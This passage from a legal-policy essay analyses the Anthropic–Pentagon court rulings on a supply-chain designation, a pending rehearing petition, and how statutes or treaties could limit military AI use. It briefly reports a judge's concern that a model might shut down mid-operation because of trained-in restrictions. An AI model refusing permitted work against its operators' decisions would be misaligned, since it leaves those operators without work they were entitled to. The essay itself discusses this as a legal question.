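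The ruling may also favour weak harm limits over strong ones. Katsas attributed the Pentagon's fear to Anthropic being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A developer that put the same ban in a contract but trained its model to obey every request would be harder to accuse of manipulation, though its ban would not stop a customer that ignored it.

### Where the rulings conflict

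RedState reports that, according to the majority, the two rulings can coexist because the statutes define the risk differently. This reasoning is convincing on the definitions, but it does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both applied the First Amendment to largely the same events. Katsas agreed with Lin that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but disagreed about whether that advocacy caused the exclusion.

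Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for Katsas's view, because Hegseth threatened the designation in private, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the contract term. Michael's memorandum is better evidence for Lin's view, because it lists Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Amodei had also published an essay and given an interview about military AI before the ultimatum, so Hegseth may have been reacting to them.

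The courts were also reviewing different penalties. A refusal to accept a contract term could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit upheld. Lin was also reviewing a ban that would stop a boot maker from using Claude in its civilian business, and it is much harder to see why the same refusal would lead the government to impose that.

Neither court decided which standard is right. Lin wrote in her preliminary injunction that questions about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the extent of lawful use were "not for this Court to answer", as the Cato Institute quotes her. Katsas described two dangers: a model that shuts down during an important operation, and an unrestricted model that picks the wrong targets for lethal force. He left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance these dangers for the Pentagon.

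### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, with the petition still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The prediction relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and federal appeals courts grant very few such petitions, but this one has a better chance than most because the ruling was divided and affects a whole industry.

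If the court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment in the meantime. That alone would not lift the designation, because the court refused in April to suspend it. If the court denies a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

Anthropic's win in California has so far not put Claude back into Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active requirement and to check for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. Anthropic has kept its two bans, but they restrain the Pentagon only in work that uses Claude.

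### Turning a limit into law

The Pentagon could not avoid a statutory limit by changing suppliers or building its own model. If Congress forbade the military to search purchased location data without a warrant, every licence for "any lawful use" would stop covering such searches when the statute took effect.

A statute would also change what officials do. If a search were illegal, rather than only a breach of a usage policy, military lawyers would have to advise against it, and the inspector general and Congress would have a clear reason to investigate. The executive branch would still interpret the statute first, often in secret, so Congress would need to write it in terms that are hard to interpret loosely.

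The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported Anthropic in court, says these questions clearly belong to Congress. Michael complained that a company was adding rules to those of Congress. That complaint would not apply to a rule Congress made itself, though he could still call the rule unwise.

Congress often legislates for the Pentagon through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the department and approves its programmes. The effect of a provision depends on its type, as the act for 2025 shows. The act declares that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This resembles a harm limit, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty attached. The act also requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but this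 requirement does not restrict the weapons.

Congress could do more by putting Directive 3000.09's senior review of autonomous weapons into a statute. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which may waive "non-statutory requirements", could then no longer waive the review. If the Army fielded an autonomous drone without the review, it would break the law, and a licence for any lawful use would not cover the drone. The deputy secretary could waive the review only if Congress had kept his power to do so.

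A law that allowed autonomous weapons with senior officials' approval would be weaker than Anthropic's ban, because officials could approve a drone that selects and attacks people by itself. To match the ban, Congress would have to forbid such weapons and decide whether to exempt missile defences. A company and a customer can settle that exemption more easily in a contract, because they can amend it later.

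On surveillance, Congress could start from the bill on purchased data that the House passed in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The bill applied to law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so it would probably have covered a military counterintelligence unit that bought data on the movements of a whole city. It is less clear whether it would have covered an ordinary military headquarters, since most are neither police nor intelligence agencies. A limit on how the military may *use* such data would close that gap and also cover records that another agency had bought and passed on.

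Any of these laws would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company insisted on two such limits, so he might well refuse to sign them into law. Congress could instead require military suppliers to license their models for every lawful use. A developer that objected would then have to give up military sales.

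### What a treaty would change

A treaty could narrow what "any lawful use" permits in many countries at once, but only in those that join it. After the UN talks in November 2026, government experts have two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, so developers cannot count on a treaty before the end of 2028.

Even with a binding agreement, each government could decide whether to join. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. If Britain joined and the United States did not, "any lawful use" would permit different things for their armies, as it already does for cluster munitions. A rule that most states followed might eventually bind others as customary law, but a state that objects consistently from the start is usually not bound.

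The ban on blinding lasers shows how long a rule can take to become binding law, even when a government already agrees with it. In 1995 the Pentagon adopted a policy against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and states agreed a protocol banning them a few weeks later. The United States did not join the protocol until 2009. In 2000, an American contractor with a software licence for any lawful use could probably have used the software to design such a laser, although Pentagon policy was against it. By 2010 the same licence would not have covered the work, so the software company would not have needed to forbid it separately.
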